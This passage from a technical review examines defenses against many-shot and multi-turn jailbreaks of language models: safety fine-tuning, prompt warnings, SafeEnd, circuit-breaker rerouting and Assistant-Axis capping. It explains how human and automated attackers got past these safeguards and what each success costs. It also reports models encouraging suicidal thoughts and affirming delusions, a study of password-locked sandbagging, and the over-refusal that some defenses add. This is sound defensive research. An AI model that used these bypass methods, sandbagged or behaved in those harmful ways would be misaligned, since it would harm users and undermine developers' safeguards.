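Neither the amount of training nor the basic method explains the difference. The 4,000 items would total about 33 million tokens even if each filled 8,192, and Anthropic's supervised run used more than 30 times as many. Both teams trained a model to give a good final reply after bad examples.

The length of the training prompts is a more plausible explanation. Anthropic trained on up to 10 shots and tested on up to 30, so part of its curve covers prompts longer than any in training. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on up to 49 or 65 shots and tested on up to 48, so their flat slopes all come from lengths covered in training, and they have no evidence about longer prompts. Length may not fully explain the difference, though, because Anthropic's curve also included 1 to 10 shots. If the model had learned to ignore examples in that range, the curve should have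 flattened at least partly.

*LongSafety* (2024) gives some evidence that length matters. It fine-tuned the same Llama model and a small Qwen model on long-context safety data, which improved their safety in long contexts more than a short-context version of the data did. However, the comparison uses an overall safety score and doesn't measure the slope of a many-shot attack.

The models differed too. Anil and colleagues found higher exponents in larger models, so a method that flattens the curve of an 8-billion-parameter model might work less well on a larger one.

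Meta had already tried this kind of training on the same model family. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), its technical report, describes fine-tuning on safe replies that follow unsafe examples, and reports that this effectively neutralized attacks of up to 256 shots. Yet the released 8B model failed almost half of the Harmful1 attacks at 48 shots. Its failures on insults are less surprising, because the thirteen hazard categories that Meta used for its safety classifier include hate and defamation but not ordinary rudeness. That can't explain the Harmful1 failures, though Meta may have tested a larger model or an easier version of the attack. Because this kind of training seemed fully effective in the developer's own tests and then failed in someone else's, the 2025 result should also be treated with caution.

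Changing one factor at a time would settle most of this. Someone could train the Llama model on the 2025 data, truncated to 10 shots, and test it on prompts of 11 to 48 shots. If the slope returned, length would be the main explanation. If it stayed flat, the next step would be to repeat the full recipe on larger models. Both experiments should count harmful replies as well as measure NLL, because the 2024 mitigation tests measured only NLL.

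### The context window that was sixteen times longer

Ackerman and Panickssery estimate how many shots it would take to defeat their defense. On Harmful1, they judge that jailbreaks begin when the negative log-likelihood per token falls to about 1.0. Extending the trained model's trend line to that level gives about 2^8, or 256, shots. They estimate that this prompt would be around 32,000 tokens long, four times what they say the model can accept, so by their account the attack wouldn't fit.

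The paper gives the context window of Llama 3.1 8B as 8,192 tokens. Meta's model card, *Llama 3.1 8B*, lists 128,000 for both the pretrained and chat versions, and Meta's release post, *Introducing Llama 3.1* (2024), gives the same figure. An attack of 32,000 tokens would fill only a quarter of the real window. The tests that the paper describes as reaching the full window covered about a sixteenth of it.

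This reverses the meaning of the estimate. If it is right, a user could break the defense with a single prompt that the model accepts. At three dollars per million tokens, the 48-shot attack on the original model costs two or three cents, and this prompt would cost about ten cents, which is far from prohibitive.

The estimate is fragile because the line is nearly flat, so small changes in it move the crossing point a long way. The logarithm of the NLL is zero when the NLL is 1.0. For the trained model with real tags, the line starts at 0.10 and falls by 0.011 per doubling, so it reaches zero after 0.10/0.011 ≈ 9.1 doublings, or roughly 550 shots. With imitation tags, the slope is −0.013 and the line reaches zero at about 200 shots. The stated margin of error on the slope for real tags, ±0.002, alone puts the crossing anywhere from about 200 to 2,200 shots. The estimate implies about 125 tokens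 per shot, so the context window holds around 1,000 shots, and the crossing could fall on either side of that limit.

The threshold is even less certain. When the original model faced imitation tags at 48 shots, the logarithm of its NLL had already dropped to −0.06, below the supposed danger level, yet 99% of its replies were still appropriate. Using −0.06 as the threshold for the trained model moves the predicted failure from about 550 shots to more than 20,000, far more than the context window could hold. The published numbers are therefore compatible both with an attack that works at about 550 shots and with no workable many-shot attack on this model. Running the test at 256 and 1,000 shots would be much more informative than any extrapolation.

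### Longer prompts and attackers who adapt

Ackerman and Panickssery consider whether the slope could turn downward beyond the lengths they tested. They think it unlikely, because Anthropic saw no change of slope in attacks of hundreds of shots on larger models. But those models hadn't had this training, and a curve that training has flattened up to 48 shots might well bend beyond that length. They suggest that fine-tuning on longer attacks would then fix the problem. This is plausible, though each extension makes the training data longer, and longer data takes more compute to process.

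In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. In many of their tests, attack success peaked at 512 to 1,024 tokens, declined as the prompt grew, and climbed steeply again near the maximum length. A line fitted only to results from prompts of up to 8,000 tokens would miss that last climb.

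Success in those tests depended more on the length of the prompt than on how harmful its examples were. Kim and colleagues conclude that training on harmful examples may not be enough, because the models seem to develop a general tendency to answer whatever comes next. They didn't test a model with the 2025 training, which might resist long prompts better. They also measured only whether a model answered forbidden requests. A long prompt with nothing insulting in it is unlikely to make a model insulting, so this weakness probably matters less for preventing harmful characters than for keeping a model from giving out dangerous information.

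None of these studies tested the trained Llama model against an attacker who knew how it had been trained. The test prompts followed the same design as the training prompts, with new questions and sometimes new sources. An adaptive attacker could look for a format that the training missed, add a second jailbreak, or abandon long lists of examples and draw the character out over several turns. Other kinds of safety training address that last approach. The 2025 experiment therefore shows that the training makes one attack much harder, at up to 48 shots, when the attacker doesn't adapt it.

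No published work appears to repeat the experiment on a larger model or at the full context length. The most recent work on many-shot defense, *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026), adds a safe example to the end of the prompt instead of changing the model's weights.

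## Adding warnings and refusals to the prompt

A company that runs a model as a service can add instructions, warnings or example refusals before or after whatever the user sends, at very little expense and without changing the weights. Wolf and colleagues' theorem on protective prefixes implies that a long enough prompt can outweigh fixed text of this kind, but it doesn't establish how well the text works against prompts of ordinary length. In the published tests, the text's effectiveness depends heavily on where it is placed.

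### Two defenses tested in 2024

*Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* (2023) proposed In-Context Defense, which reverses the attacker's method. The developer collects harmful requests with the model's refusals and places these exchanges before the user's prompt. Anil and colleagues tried it on Claude 2.0 with 20 refusals. They also tried a Cautionary Warning Defense, which adds a paragraph before the prompt to warn the model that the coming question may be a trick, and a sentence after the question to remind it to reply only if that fits its principles.

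The refusals cut the success rate of a 205-shot attack from 61% to 54%, and the warnings cut it to 2%. Results were similar for shorter attacks, down to 8 shots. According to the paper's main text, these figures cover only deceptive requests, but its appendix describes 256 questions from every category. The appendix is probably right, because 61% is closer to Claude 2.0's average over the four categories at 205 shots (about 59%) than to its rate for deception alone (73%).

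Twenty good examples probably won't do much against 205 bad ones if each example counts as a piece of evidence. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that more refusals might help, but consider it impractical to keep adding them as the attack gets longer.

The warnings did far better with far fewer words. Perhaps an explicit instruction is more effective than an example, or perhaps it mattered that one of the warnings came after the question. The experiment can't separate these explanations, because the team reports no test of either warning alone. The team also left the warnings' effect on ordinary use for later study, so the 2% may have come with a good deal of over-refusal.

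Example refusals can even weaken an existing protective prompt. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added examples to two kinds of system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to a model). The examples raised the share of safe replies by 2.0% on average when the prompt told the model that it was a safe assistant. They lowered that share by 6.6% on average, and by 21.2% in the worst case, when the prompt described safe answering as a task. The paper's explanation is that examples reinforce a role but draw attention away from a task. This may be true, but the paper's mathematics does not rule out examples drawing attention away from a role as well.

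### SafeEnd and the drift it is meant to reverse

In *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, Kejia Chen, Jiawen Zhang and colleagues propose a defense called SafeEnd, which adds a single example refusal after the user's question. The example is the same for every model and prompt. It consists of a question about getting around security checks and a two-sentence reply declining to help.

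The idea came from looking at the internal states of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The team recorded the states that harmful and harmless prompts produce on their own, and found the two directions along which those states vary most. It then put more and more harmful examples in front of one fixed harmful request and plotted the model's state at the last token. With one example, the state lay among those of the harmful prompts, which the model refuses. With 2, 4 and 8 examples, it moved steadily toward those of the harmless prompts, and by 16 it lay among them.

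The SafeEnd team interprets this drift as temporary fine-tuning. On this account, harmful examples affect the model roughly as training on them would, but only for that prompt. One well-placed refusal would then act as a training step in the opposite direction.

### How far the fine-tuning account holds

Part of the account rests on an exact result from Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*. In each block of a transformer, the network design behind these models, an attention layer gathers information from earlier text and passes it to a small neural network. Let a be the attention layer's output for the query alone, a_C its output when the examples come first, and W the weights of the next layer. That layer computes W·a_C. The same output results without the examples if W changes by

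ΔW = W(a_C − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

For example, with single numbers, if W = 2, a = 1 and a_C = 3, the output with examples is 2 × 3 = 6. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 2 × 1 / 1 = 4, so the new weight is 6, and the output is again 6 × 1 = 6.

The identity is weaker than it may look. ΔW depends on the query, so each new query needs a new ΔW, whereas real fine-tuning changes the weights once for all queries. Dherin and colleagues also note that any series of additive changes can be written as gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on some suitably chosen loss (the error that training reduces). For the account to hold, that loss must be the one used in training on harmful answers. They show such a match for a simplified network with specially chosen weights, but say that an exact match for general networks "appears analytically intractable". In their experiments, small models learn linear functions.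 *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends the identity to deeper blocks but also tests it only on linear regression.

The SafeEnd team adds a first-order approximation. Write Z for the model's internal state at the query, L_i for the loss on the i-th harmful answer, and η for the size of a training step. The symbol ∇ stands for the rate of change as the weights change. One small step of training on N harmful answers shifts the state by about

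ΔZ ≈ −(η/N)·Σ ∇Z·∇L_i

This approximation works because a short stretch of a curve is nearly straight, and its error shrinks with the square of η. It adequately describes a small amount of real fine-tuning. But the paper claims to prove what happens when a model reads N examples, and its derivation assumes the result by defining the state after reading as the state after a small fine-tuning step.

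The formula also doesn't adequately explain why the attack gets stronger with more examples, which was its purpose. Because it divides by N, it gives an average. If every example pushes equally hard, a hundred examples shift the state no further than one, so the attack should not get stronger unless η also grows, and the derivation gives no reason why it would. An approximation for small steps is also an odd choice for describing a change large enough to turn a refusal into an answer. The team makes a more modest claim in its limitations section, where it calls the account an approximation that misses some details of real models.

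Tests on real language models give the account mixed support at best. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, compared in-context learning with gradient descent in LLaMa-7B, an early Meta model. The two methods responded differently to the order of the examples and changed the model's output probabilities in different ways, so the paper calls their equivalence an open hypothesis. The SafeEnd paper cites this study in support of the account.

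Kim and colleagues found that harmless exchanges, and even meaningless filler, jailbroke Llama models about as often as harmful examples, or more often. If many-shot prompts worked like harmful fine-tuning, harmful examples should work better. Harmful examples did work better on the version of Llama-3.1-8B without instruction tuning, so safety training may have changed what the model learns from a long prompt. *What do safety-aligned LLMs learn from mixed compliance demonstrations?* reports that harmless examples raise harmful compliance in some models and lower it in others. The drift that the SafeEnd team plotted may well be real, but the plots don't show that training-like updates cause it.

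The team's account of how the defense works has another problem. It treats the total shift at the query as the sum of a harmful part and a restoring part from the added refusal. But in Llama and Qwen, the state at each token depends only on that token and the ones before it, so a refusal placed after the query cannot change the query's state. The refusal can only affect what the model computes afterwards, including at the point where the reply begins.

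### What SafeEnd did to the success rate

The team tested SafeEnd against four attacks, two many-shot and two spread over several turns, on two sets of harmful requests. Across these eight combinations, SafeEnd cut the average success rate from 76.7% to 2.8% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.2% to 1.9% for Qwen2.5-7B. On Llama-3.1-8B, two methods that retrain the model left the average at 33.3% and 30.3%, and In-Context Defense with ten refusals left it at about 66%.

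Longer attacks did no better against the defense. From 32 to 256 shots, their success rate stayed at or below about 4.2% on Llama and 3.5% on Qwen. It also stayed low on Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, but the defense had little room to help there, since without it the attack succeeded only 10.7% and 12.1% of the time at 256 shots.

The most informative experiment moved the same refusal around. These are the success rates against Llama-3.1-8B on one of the two request sets, at 32 shots for the many-shot attack:

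| Position of the refusal | Many-shot attack | Multi-turn attack |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 63.5% | 77.0% |
| Start of the prompt | 58.0% | 71.5% |
| Middle | 42.5% | 55.8% |
| End, after the question | 4.2% | 0.0% |

An average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the fine-tuning formula predicts the same shift from all three positions. A refusal at the start took off only five or six points, which also counts against the team's further suggestion that one refusal can outweigh many harmful examples because safety training has made refusals unusually powerful. A simpler explanation is that the model gives most weight to whatever it read last. This would also fit the 2024 results, in which the defense that failed came entirely before the attack and the one that worked came partly after it.

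Some of the paper's figures conflict. The table entries for Llama average 2.3%, not 2.8%. Qwen's undefended rate at 32 shots is 39.5% in one place and 22.0% in another. These inconsistencies don't undermine the main result, but they make the small differences hard to interpret.

### Does the model still answer the question?

SafeEnd ends the prompt with a finished exchange about a different request. The model might go back to the user's question and refuse it, as the team intends. It might also continue from the refusal it has just read, or treat the security question as the current one. A judge looking for harmful content would pass all three replies.

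The multi-turn results make this a serious possibility. With SafeEnd, both multi-turn attacks had a 0.0% success rate on both request sets and all four models in the main test. Without it, one of them succeeded every time against GPT-4o on one request set. The many-shot attacks, which were much weaker against GPT-4o without SafeEnd, still succeeded 4 to 5% of the time with it. It would be surprising if a refusal stopped all of the stronger attacks but only most of the weaker ones, unless something about the format was preventing an answer.

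But Llama still solved 77.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, down from 78.1%, which it could not have done if it had lost track of the questions. Its average over seven benchmarks fell from 33.9 to 33.6. Over-refusal hardly changed on Llama, and on Qwen it rose from 1.6% to 3.2% on one test. So if the team added the refusal in the same way throughout, the model can answer harmless questions despite it.

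Sample replies would help settle the matter, but the paper includes none. Another useful test would be to end a many-shot attack with a harmless question, add the refusal, and check whether the model answers properly. If the defense relies on confusion about which question to answer, the attacker would still fail at first, but might only need to make the question clearer.

### One automated judge

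Llama Guard 3, Meta's safety classifier, was the only judge of whether each attack had succeeded. The paper cites an appendix for checks of this choice, but the appendix doesn't contain them. The team also used Llama Guard to confirm that the harmful examples in its prompts were unsafe. The classifier should therefore be best at catching replies that imitate those examples, and it might miss harmful replies in another style.

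Other teams have found that automated judges make mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared several, including Llama Guard, and chose GPT-4o, which was right more than 96% of the time. Anil and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts differed from the labels supplied with HarmBench on 9% of 200,000 samples. Errors of that size can't account for the difference between 4.2% and 63.5%, but they are larger than the gap between 4.2% and zero, and they could hide a gradual weakening between 32 and 256 shots.

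### The price for an attacker

Even taken at face value, these success rates don't make an attack expensive. A 205-shot attempt costs 21 cents, so dividing by the success rate gives 34 cents per success without the warnings and $10.50 with them. The prompts that the SafeEnd team lists average at most 5,330 tokens, or about 1.6 cents at the same three dollars per million. Cutting their success rate from 63.5% to 4.2% raises the cost per success fifteenfold, from 2.5 cents to 38 cents, which is still trivial. These estimates assume that every request has the same chance of success on every try. If only the easiest requests ever get through, the hardest may cost much more.

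They also assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defense. SafeEnd's refusal is fixed, and the paper prints its full text, so an attacker can know exactly what the model will read after the question. None of the four attacks was designed with that knowledge, and the team asks for tests with more adaptive attackers. Researchers had also reported near-zero attack success rates for most of the twelve defenses that Nasr and colleagues attacked in 2025, before anyone designed attacks for them. *Safety Context Injection* (2026) describes a less predictable alternative, in which a separate system must analyse each query and add a safety report to the prompt before the model can reply. Anyone who runs an open model at home can leave out the text that these defenses add.

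A more basic problem with harmful characters is that a refusal is often the wrong example to give. When a many-shot prompt has made a model insulting and the user asks about buying a guitar, the right response is a polite answer. An exchange about security checks shows the model how to decline a request, which doesn't help with tone. The 2024 reminder to keep to one's principles is broader and might work for harmful characters too, but Anil and colleagues tested it only on forbidden requests, and the SafeEnd team didn't test insults either.

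## Changing the internal representations behind harmful answers

Unlike a warning in the prompt, retraining changes the model itself. In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) retrained models so that the internal states behind harmful answers no longer lead to those answers. This cut the success rate of single-prompt attacks to about a tenth of its former level. About two months later, people who attacked one of the retrained models over several turns succeeded most of the time. Work from 2026 targets the character directly by keeping a model near its usual assistant persona.

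### Two sets of text and two losses

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, every token has an internal state, which is a list of numbers (4,096 of them in Llama-3-8B) that the next layer takes as input. Researchers call this list a representation and treat it as a vector, with a direction and a length. Representation rerouting, the main method in the paper by Zou and colleagues, changes the direction of the representations of harmful text and leaves the others unchanged.

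The training uses two sets of text. The circuit breaker set contains harmful requests with answers that comply. The team had a model without safety training write them, and removed any that were too similar to the HarmBench requests it planned to test on. The retain set contains text that the model should handle as before, such as ordinary conversations and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

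Because Llama 3 already refused many harmful requests, the team added examples of refusals to its retain set so that training wouldn't damage this behavior. They also deleted some of the requests in the circuit breaker set but kept the harmful answers, so that training would reach the internal states the model enters after it fails to refuse.

At every step, the training compares a frozen copy of the original model with the copy it is changing. Write r(x) for the original model's state on a text x and r′(x) for the new model's state. The two losses are

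rerouting loss = max(0, cos(r(x), r′(x))), for x from the circuit breaker set

retain loss = ‖r(x) − r′(x)‖, for x from the retain set

The cosine is 1 if two states point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Suppose the original state on a harmful text is (3, 4). If the new state is (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25 = 0.96, and training keeps turning the new state away from the original. If the new state is (4, −3), the cosine is 0 and this stops, because the max(0, …) means that turning the state past a right angle doesn't lower the loss any further. The retain loss is the plain distance between the old and new states on harmless text, so it is zero only if the two are identical.

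The balance between the two changes as training goes on. At step t of T, the total loss is

α(1 − t/2T) × rerouting loss + α(t/2T) × retain loss

For Llama 3, the team set α to 10. The weight on rerouting therefore falls from 10 to 7.5 halfway through training and 5 at the end, while the weight on retaining rises from 0 to 2.5 and then 5. Training first breaks the harmful states, then gradually repairs whatever else it disturbed.

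The method takes developers little time and computing power. Zou and colleagues applied the rerouting loss only at layers 10 and 20 and trained for 150 steps, which took 20 minutes on one graphics processor. When they then supplied the start of a harmful answer, the model's internal states began to diverge from the original model's at layer 10, before it had generated any text itself. The later layers receive unusable input, and the answer often becomes gibberish.

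### Why one defense was supposed to stop every attack

Training on many-shot prompts prepares a model for that form of attack, but attackers can move to another, which developers then have to patch. Zou and colleagues wanted to escape this pattern. Jailbreaks take endless forms, but all of them have to make the model produce harmful content. Zou and colleagues argue that the representation behind that content is "independent of any attack capable of eliciting it". A developer would then need to cover the harmful outputs rather than all the prompts that might produce them, and the outputs are a more manageable set. The attacker would also have to keep control throughout the answer, because the defense could interrupt at any token.

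In terms of Wolf and colleagues' mixture theory, changing these representations is an attempt to remove the model's harmful component. If it succeeded completely, no amount of effort would be enough to prompt the model into a harmful character.

However, the training depended partly on the prompt, because the team applied the rerouting loss to the user's text in the circuit breaker set as well as to the assistant's. The model may therefore have learned partly to react to harmful requests, which an attacker can reword.

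The protection also depends on which harms the training covers. When the team trained a separate version on each of six categories of harm, each version did well in its own category, and how well it did in the others depended largely on how similar they were to the one it was trained on. Training on broad categories such as illegal activities carried over better than training on narrow ones such as cybercrime.

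Zou and colleagues say their method is for content a model should *never* produce. Instructions for making a nerve agent fit that description, but some of what a harmful character says fits it less well. A novelist may ask for an insult in a line of dialogue, and a narcissistic manner has no particular content that a developer could collect for training. The team also extended the method from answers to actions, and an agent version of Llama 3 carried out 58% of harmful requests before rerouting and 8% after. They suggest that a different circuit breaker set might deal with traits such as dishonesty or power-seeking, but they didn't test this.

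### The results on single prompts

The team tested ten conditions on HarmBench, including requests with no attack. The table gives the share of harmful requests that succeeded under some of these conditions, followed by two measures of general ability.

| Test | Mistral-7B, original | Mistral-7B, rerouted | Llama-3-8B, original | Llama-3-8B, rerouted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8% | 4.9% | 12.4% | 1.2% |
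| Another model rewrites the prompt | 69.5% | 23.3% | 18.7% | 7.5% |
| Gradient search for a prompt | 88.7% | 11.2% | 44.5% | 2.5% |
| Translation into other languages | 34.1% | 7.3% | 19.3% | 3.5% |
| Average of all ten conditions | 76.7% | 9.8% | 38.1% | 3.8% |
| Conversation score (MT-Bench, out of 10) | 7.60 | 7.53 | 8.05 | 8.00 |
| Average of six knowledge and reasoning tests | 65.4 | 65.4 | 68.8 | 68.3 |

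The models lost almost no ability, but they refused ordinary requests somewhat more often. On 500 such requests from real users, Mistral's refusal rate rose from 2.0% to 3.4% and Llama's from 2.2% to 6.2%, while Claude 3 Opus, a commercial model of the time, refused 20.6%.

The averages overstate the increase in effort per success, because attackers can choose their method. Among attacks that use only the prompt's text, the best one against Mistral succeeded 93.4% of the time before rerouting, and the best one afterwards succeeded 23.3% of the time. For Llama, the rate fell from 44.5% to 7.5%. If every attempt takes the same effort, each success took four to six times as much effort after rerouting, compared with eight to ten times on the averages, which is still a good result for 20 minutes of training.

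None of these attacks was designed for this defense, and Zou and colleagues limit their claims to single-turn conversations.

### What happened over several turns

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) asked experienced red-teamers to attack four hardened versions of Llama-3-8B through a chat window. Up to three people could try each request, with up to 30 minutes each. The targets included the rerouted model and Cygnet, a Gray Swan AI model that combines rerouting with other ways of controlling internal states. Zou and colleagues had reported a 0% success rate on Cygnet for every attack that did not involve the model's internals.

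The red-teamers succeeded on 70.4% of 240 requests against Cygnet. Successful attacks took 16.5 minutes on average, compared with 13.9 minutes against the model with rerouting alone. Those averages exclude failures. Adding half an hour for each of the 71 failed requests on Cygnet gives about 29 minutes of skilled work per success, or $24 at an illustrative $50 an hour. That is over a hundred times the 21 cents for a long many-shot prompt, but almost anyone with a reason to try could still easily afford it.

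In this study, requests for harassment and bullying, the HarmBench category nearest to a harmful character, were harder for automated attacks than for human red-teamers. Automated tests may therefore make a model look safest in an area where people can still break it. The red-teamers also disliked using the rerouted model. One reported that even a question about what doctors do could end in gibberish once the answer touched on disease, and another said that a single gibberish reply spoiled the rest of the conversation. These impressions come from an optional survey of people who were trying to break the model, but they suggest that the 6.2% refusal rate on ordinary requests understates the problem for anyone working near sensitive topics.

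A program can replace the skilled human. Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, had one language model attack the rerouted Llama over at most ten turns, with up to ten chances to go back and rephrase. The attack succeeded in 54.2% of attempts. They compared this with the 3.8% average that Zou and colleagues had found for single-turn attacks, but the two figures come from different requests and different judges. Bullwinkel and colleagues also found that their automated judge's verdicts didn't always match their own view of what counted as a success. Their comparison with the original Llama avoids those problems. The success rate there was only slightly higher, so rerouting made this attack barely any harder. Even if every attempt used the maximum of about 20 messages, a success would take about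 37 on average.

### Why the conversation gets through

To find out why, Bullwinkel and colleagues carried out five successful attacks by hand and examined the model's states during the final, harmful answer. They first trained a small classifier to distinguish the rerouted model's states on the circuit breaker set from its states on the retain set. The classifier was right 99.9% of the time on single-turn examples it hadn't seen.

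They then showed the model the same harmful answer, word for word, with different amounts of the conversation before it. When only the last exchange was included, the classifier tended to label more of the answer's tokens harmful. In four of the five cases, adding one more exchange sharply reduced that share, and with the whole conversation included, the answer's internal states were closer to those of the harmless examples. When a direct request for the same content came before the answer, the states moved back toward those of the harmful examples.

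Their explanation is that no single message in such a conversation looks harmful, so the model stays in a "benign" region of its internal space and complies. By the last turn it has all the context it needs to write the harmful answer, but it still represents that answer as benign, so the rerouting is never triggered.

If this is right, it undermines the main argument for the method. Zou and colleagues assumed that harmful content has its own representation however the attacker elicits it, but in these five conversations the representation depended on how the attacker elicited the content. Five conversations is a small sample, though, and the classifier was trained only on single-turn examples. It might score almost any answer at the end of a long conversation as less harmful, in which case some of the drop would come from the classifier and not from the model. Still, the attacks worked,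 so something about the conversation kept the defense from taking effect.

The number of turns may not matter. When the team put the whole conversation into one user message, the classifier gave nearly the same results. The SafeEnd team saw a similar drift with many-shot prompts. Long runs of examples might therefore get past rerouting too, but neither Zou and colleagues nor Bullwinkel and colleagues tested them.

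Adding conversations like these to the circuit breaker set might well help, but the developer would have to anticipate the forms that attacks take, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

### Attackers with more access or more computing power

Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, reached 100% success against both rerouted models by directly changing the numbers that a model receives as input. They note that such access is unrealistic for closed commercial models. The adaptive attack by Nasr and colleagues also reached 100% on HarmBench without such access, though how much computing power it used is unrecorded.

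Rerouting has held up better in tests that tamper with a model's internals. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) describes models that hide a capability unless the prompt contains a password. A fixed edit to the internal states recovered 99% of the hidden capability from a model with an ordinary lock, but none from a model whose lock used rerouting. Even fine-tuning recovered at most 19%. The paper attributes this to rerouting acting every time the model runs, so that later layers undo any fixed change made earlier. It also reports that attacks tailored to each input do break the defense, and someone who only writes prompts can tailor each one. The result is therefore evidence that rerouting resists standard tampering with a model's internals, but it provides little evidence about in-context elicitation.

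### Measuring how far a model is from its usual character

Rerouting starts from harmful content, while *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) starts from the character the model is playing. The study used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester.

For each role, they gave the model five different instructions to play it and asked 240 questions under each. They kept the answers in which the model was fully in role, according to another language model, and averaged its internal states over them. They did the same for the model's default behavior. The Assistant Axis is the difference:

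v = average state as the default Assistant − average state over all the roles

The axis is close to the main line along which the roles differ. The default Assistant sits almost at one end of that line, near the evaluators and analysts, while ghosts and bards sit at the other end. On the next nine lines of variation, the Assistant is much nearer the middle. This suggests that similarity to the Assistant is one of the main differences between characters in these models' internal representations.

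A model's position on the axis also partly predicts harmful behavior. Lu and colleagues asked models to take on a role in one message and sent a harmful request in the next. The further a model had moved from the Assistant, the more often it helped, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Models near the Assistant end very rarely helped. But roles about equally far from the Assistant can differ in how willing they are to help with harm, as a demon is more willing than an angel.

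### Activation capping

The simplest way to use the axis is to add a constant push toward the Assistant at every token. This reduces harmful answers, but Anthropic, in its own summary of the research, warns that constant steering risks damaging the model's abilities. Activation capping steps in only when the model strays. At the chosen layers, the software replaces each internal state h with

h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

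Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the state's position along the axis, with v scaled to length one, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ = 5 and the position is 7, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. If the position is 2, the minimum is −3, so the software adds 3v, which moves the position to 5 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged.

Lu and colleagues set τ at the 25th percentile of the positions in 912,000 recorded answers, which is roughly the default Assistant's average position. They capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80, all in the second half of each model.

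According to Bigelow and colleagues, a long enough prompt can outweigh the fixed shift from ordinary steering. A cap's correction grows as the prompt pushes harder, so no prompt can push the state below τ along this axis at the capped layers. But a prompt can still shift the state in any other direction, and Lu and colleagues doubt that a single linear direction captures the whole Assistant persona. They tested capping with role instructions and simulated conversations, but not with long runs of examples.

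### How much capping raised the cost

The main test used 1,100 pairs of a persona instruction and a harmful question. Without capping, between 65.3% and 88.5% of these pairs produced harmful answers, depending on the model. Similar questions with no persona produced them only 0.5 to 4.5% of the time, so the persona accounted for nearly all of the harmful answers. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no loss on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. Anthropic's summary gives the reduction as roughly 50%. The team chose its layers and threshold by comparing many settings on these same measures, so the results may look slightly better than they would on new prompts.

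A cut of 50 to 60% means that an attacker needs 2 to 2.5 times as many attempts for each success, which is very little extra work for a determined attacker. Roughly a quarter to two fifths of the prompts would still work, and these were ready-made prompts written without knowledge of the cap.

Capping may be more useful to people who aren't trying to attack the model. In simulated conversations, models drifted away from the Assistant when users confided emotional troubles or pressed the models about being conscious, but stayed close to it during coding and writing tasks. In one conversation, Llama encouraged a user's suicidal thoughts. In another, Qwen told a user with growing delusions that they were "a pioneer of the new kind of mind". When Lu and colleagues replayed the same user messages with capping, Llama recognized the signs of distress and Qwen answered more cautiously. A replay can't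 show how the user would have reacted to the better answers, but it provides direct evidence about harmful characters, which most other defenses lack.

There is no such evidence for insults, because the main test scored only answers to harmful questions. A cap ought to work against an insulting character, since "flippant" and "irreverent" are among the traits least like the default Assistant in both Qwen and Llama. The four ability tests did not include fiction, so it is unclear whether a capped Qwen could write a convincing villain. It is encouraging that it would still play a corrupt information broker while declining to give illegal advice. Lu and colleagues conclude that training only "loosely tethers" models to the Assistant. They did not test frontier or reasoning models, and they describe using capping in real products as an open challenge.

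### Other languages, and other ways to stabilize a persona

All of this work was in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) repeated the extraction in Qwen3-32B for 31 languages. The cosine between the English axis and the axes for other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, compared with 0.969 between two separate English runs.

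In all 30 other languages, the model's average default state already lies below the English threshold, so a cap set in English would also act on ordinary, harmless replies, most of all in languages with little text on the web. Yoo and colleagues did not run the capped model, so the effect on the replies is unknown. They also suggest that the model starts out closer to role-playing in languages with little web text, and that a smaller push would be enough to bring out another character. A developer would probably need a separate threshold for each language. Otherwise, an attacker could look for a language where the cap fits badly.

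Yoo and colleagues did test constant steering, against a stock prompt that tells the model to play an amoral character. Across nine languages, steering cut the share of answers that gave clear help with a harmful request from 51.1% to 22.9%. An attacker would therefore need 2.2 times as many attempts per success, which is close to the figure for capping, although the two tests used different prompts and judges.

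*Disentangling Intent from Role* (2026) uses an automated search to find personas that make a model comply with harmful requests, then trains the model to reach the same safety decision whatever persona the prompt sets up. The personas worked across several collections of harmful requests, so an attacker who finds a good one can reuse it. The training substantially lowered the success of such attacks and largely preserved the model's abilities and its willingness to answer harmless requests. It targets the decision to help rather than the persona itself, which suits a company that wants its model to play villains, but a model trained this way could still be cruel to the user while refusing.

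## Adversarial training

The persona training in *Disentangling Intent from Role* is an example of adversarial training, in which a developer uses an attack to find the model's failures, trains the model on them, and usually repeats the process as the model improves. Fine-tuning on many-shot prompts also trains a model on attacks, but the set of attacks is fixed in advance.

### A search inside a training loop

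The usual formulation comes from earlier work on neural networks such as image classifiers. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) describes one problem nested inside another. For a language model, it can take this form:

min over θ of the average over requests x of [ max over attacks a in A of L(θ, a(x)) ]

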